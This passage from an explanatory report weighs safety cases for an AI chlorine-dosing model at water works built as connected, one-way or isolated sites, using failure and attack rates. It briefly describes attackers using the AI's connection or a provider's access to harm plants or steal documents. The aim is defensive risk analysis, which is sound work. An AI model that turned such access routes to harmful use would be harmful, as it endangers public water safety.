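The formula counts every closed outlet valve as a success, even if the closure leaves the town without water. The protection system, when it works, steps in whenever an attack or error reaches it. With *b* = 0.1, that happens about 0.29 times a year at the connected works, 0.31 at the one-way works and 0.60 at the isolated works. Some of these events only stop the dosing pump, and storage tanks can cover a short closure of the valve, but the isolated works would need its tanks about twice as often. The formula also leaves out the connected works' loss of forecasts whenever the link or the provider fails.

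It also counts every harmful dose equally. A drifting model may leave the chlorine slightly too low for a day, while an attacker can wait until the river is at its dirtiest for the year and choose the worst dose the equipment allows. If the average attack that gets past the protection system hurts ten times as many people as the average error, attacks should be given ten times the weight. With *b* = 0.1, the connected works would then score 0.111, the one-way works 0.0139 and the isolated works 0.0115, so isolation would have the best score.

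The calculation also omits harm beyond the site. An intruder could steal plant documents through the AI's connection and use them against another plant, or use the provider's access to attack other customers. The dosing model has no tools to cause such harm by itself, but the calculation for an AI agent would need a separate term for it.

The formula also does not show failures that many sites share, such as an attack on one provider that hits forty plants in the same week. Thapa and colleagues found less research on failures that spread between systems than on any other part of their framework. Of their 226 sources, 23 dealt with such failures and 157 with new capabilities. They note that these counts measure what people have studied, not how often such failures happen.

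### Attackers improve and rivers don't

An operator could estimate *m* from experience. Drift depends on the river and the model, and ten years of readings would show roughly how often the forecasts went wrong. The river might change, but unlike an attacker, it wouldn't adapt its behaviour to get past the second sensor.

Attackers adapt, so past records are a poor guide to *a*. No publicly known attack has reached a plant's controls through a connected AI system, but that doesn't justify setting *a* to zero, because few such systems have been running for long and attackers have had easier targets. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate, and cite earlier findings of significant differences between the two fields. A combined case for the water works has to include frequencies for both deliberate acts and equipment failures,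 although the first is much less certain.

Even a full record of past attacks would understate the current risk if attacks were becoming more frequent. If successful attacks on such systems doubled every year, the average over the past five years would be only about a fifth of next year's rate. If attacks on all three designs became ten times as frequent as the table assumes and *b* stayed at 0.1, the connected works would have a harmful dose about once in nine years. The isolated works would become safer than the one-way works, with 0.011 harmful doses a year against 0.014. The ranking of those two changes once attacks are about five and a half times as frequent as the table assumes.

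However, the increase would probably be smaller at the two works that take updates only on removable drives, and defenders will also improve. An operator can allow for this uncertainty by calculating *F* for a range of attack rates and choosing a design that stays acceptable across most of that range.

The safety case should also name the events that would make its value of *a* obsolete, such as a break-in at the provider or a newly discovered flaw in the relay. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training runs as soon as a new problem could invalidate a safety case. The connected water works would likewise disconnect the relay and go back to ordinary dosing that day, while the engineers work out whether the case still holds.
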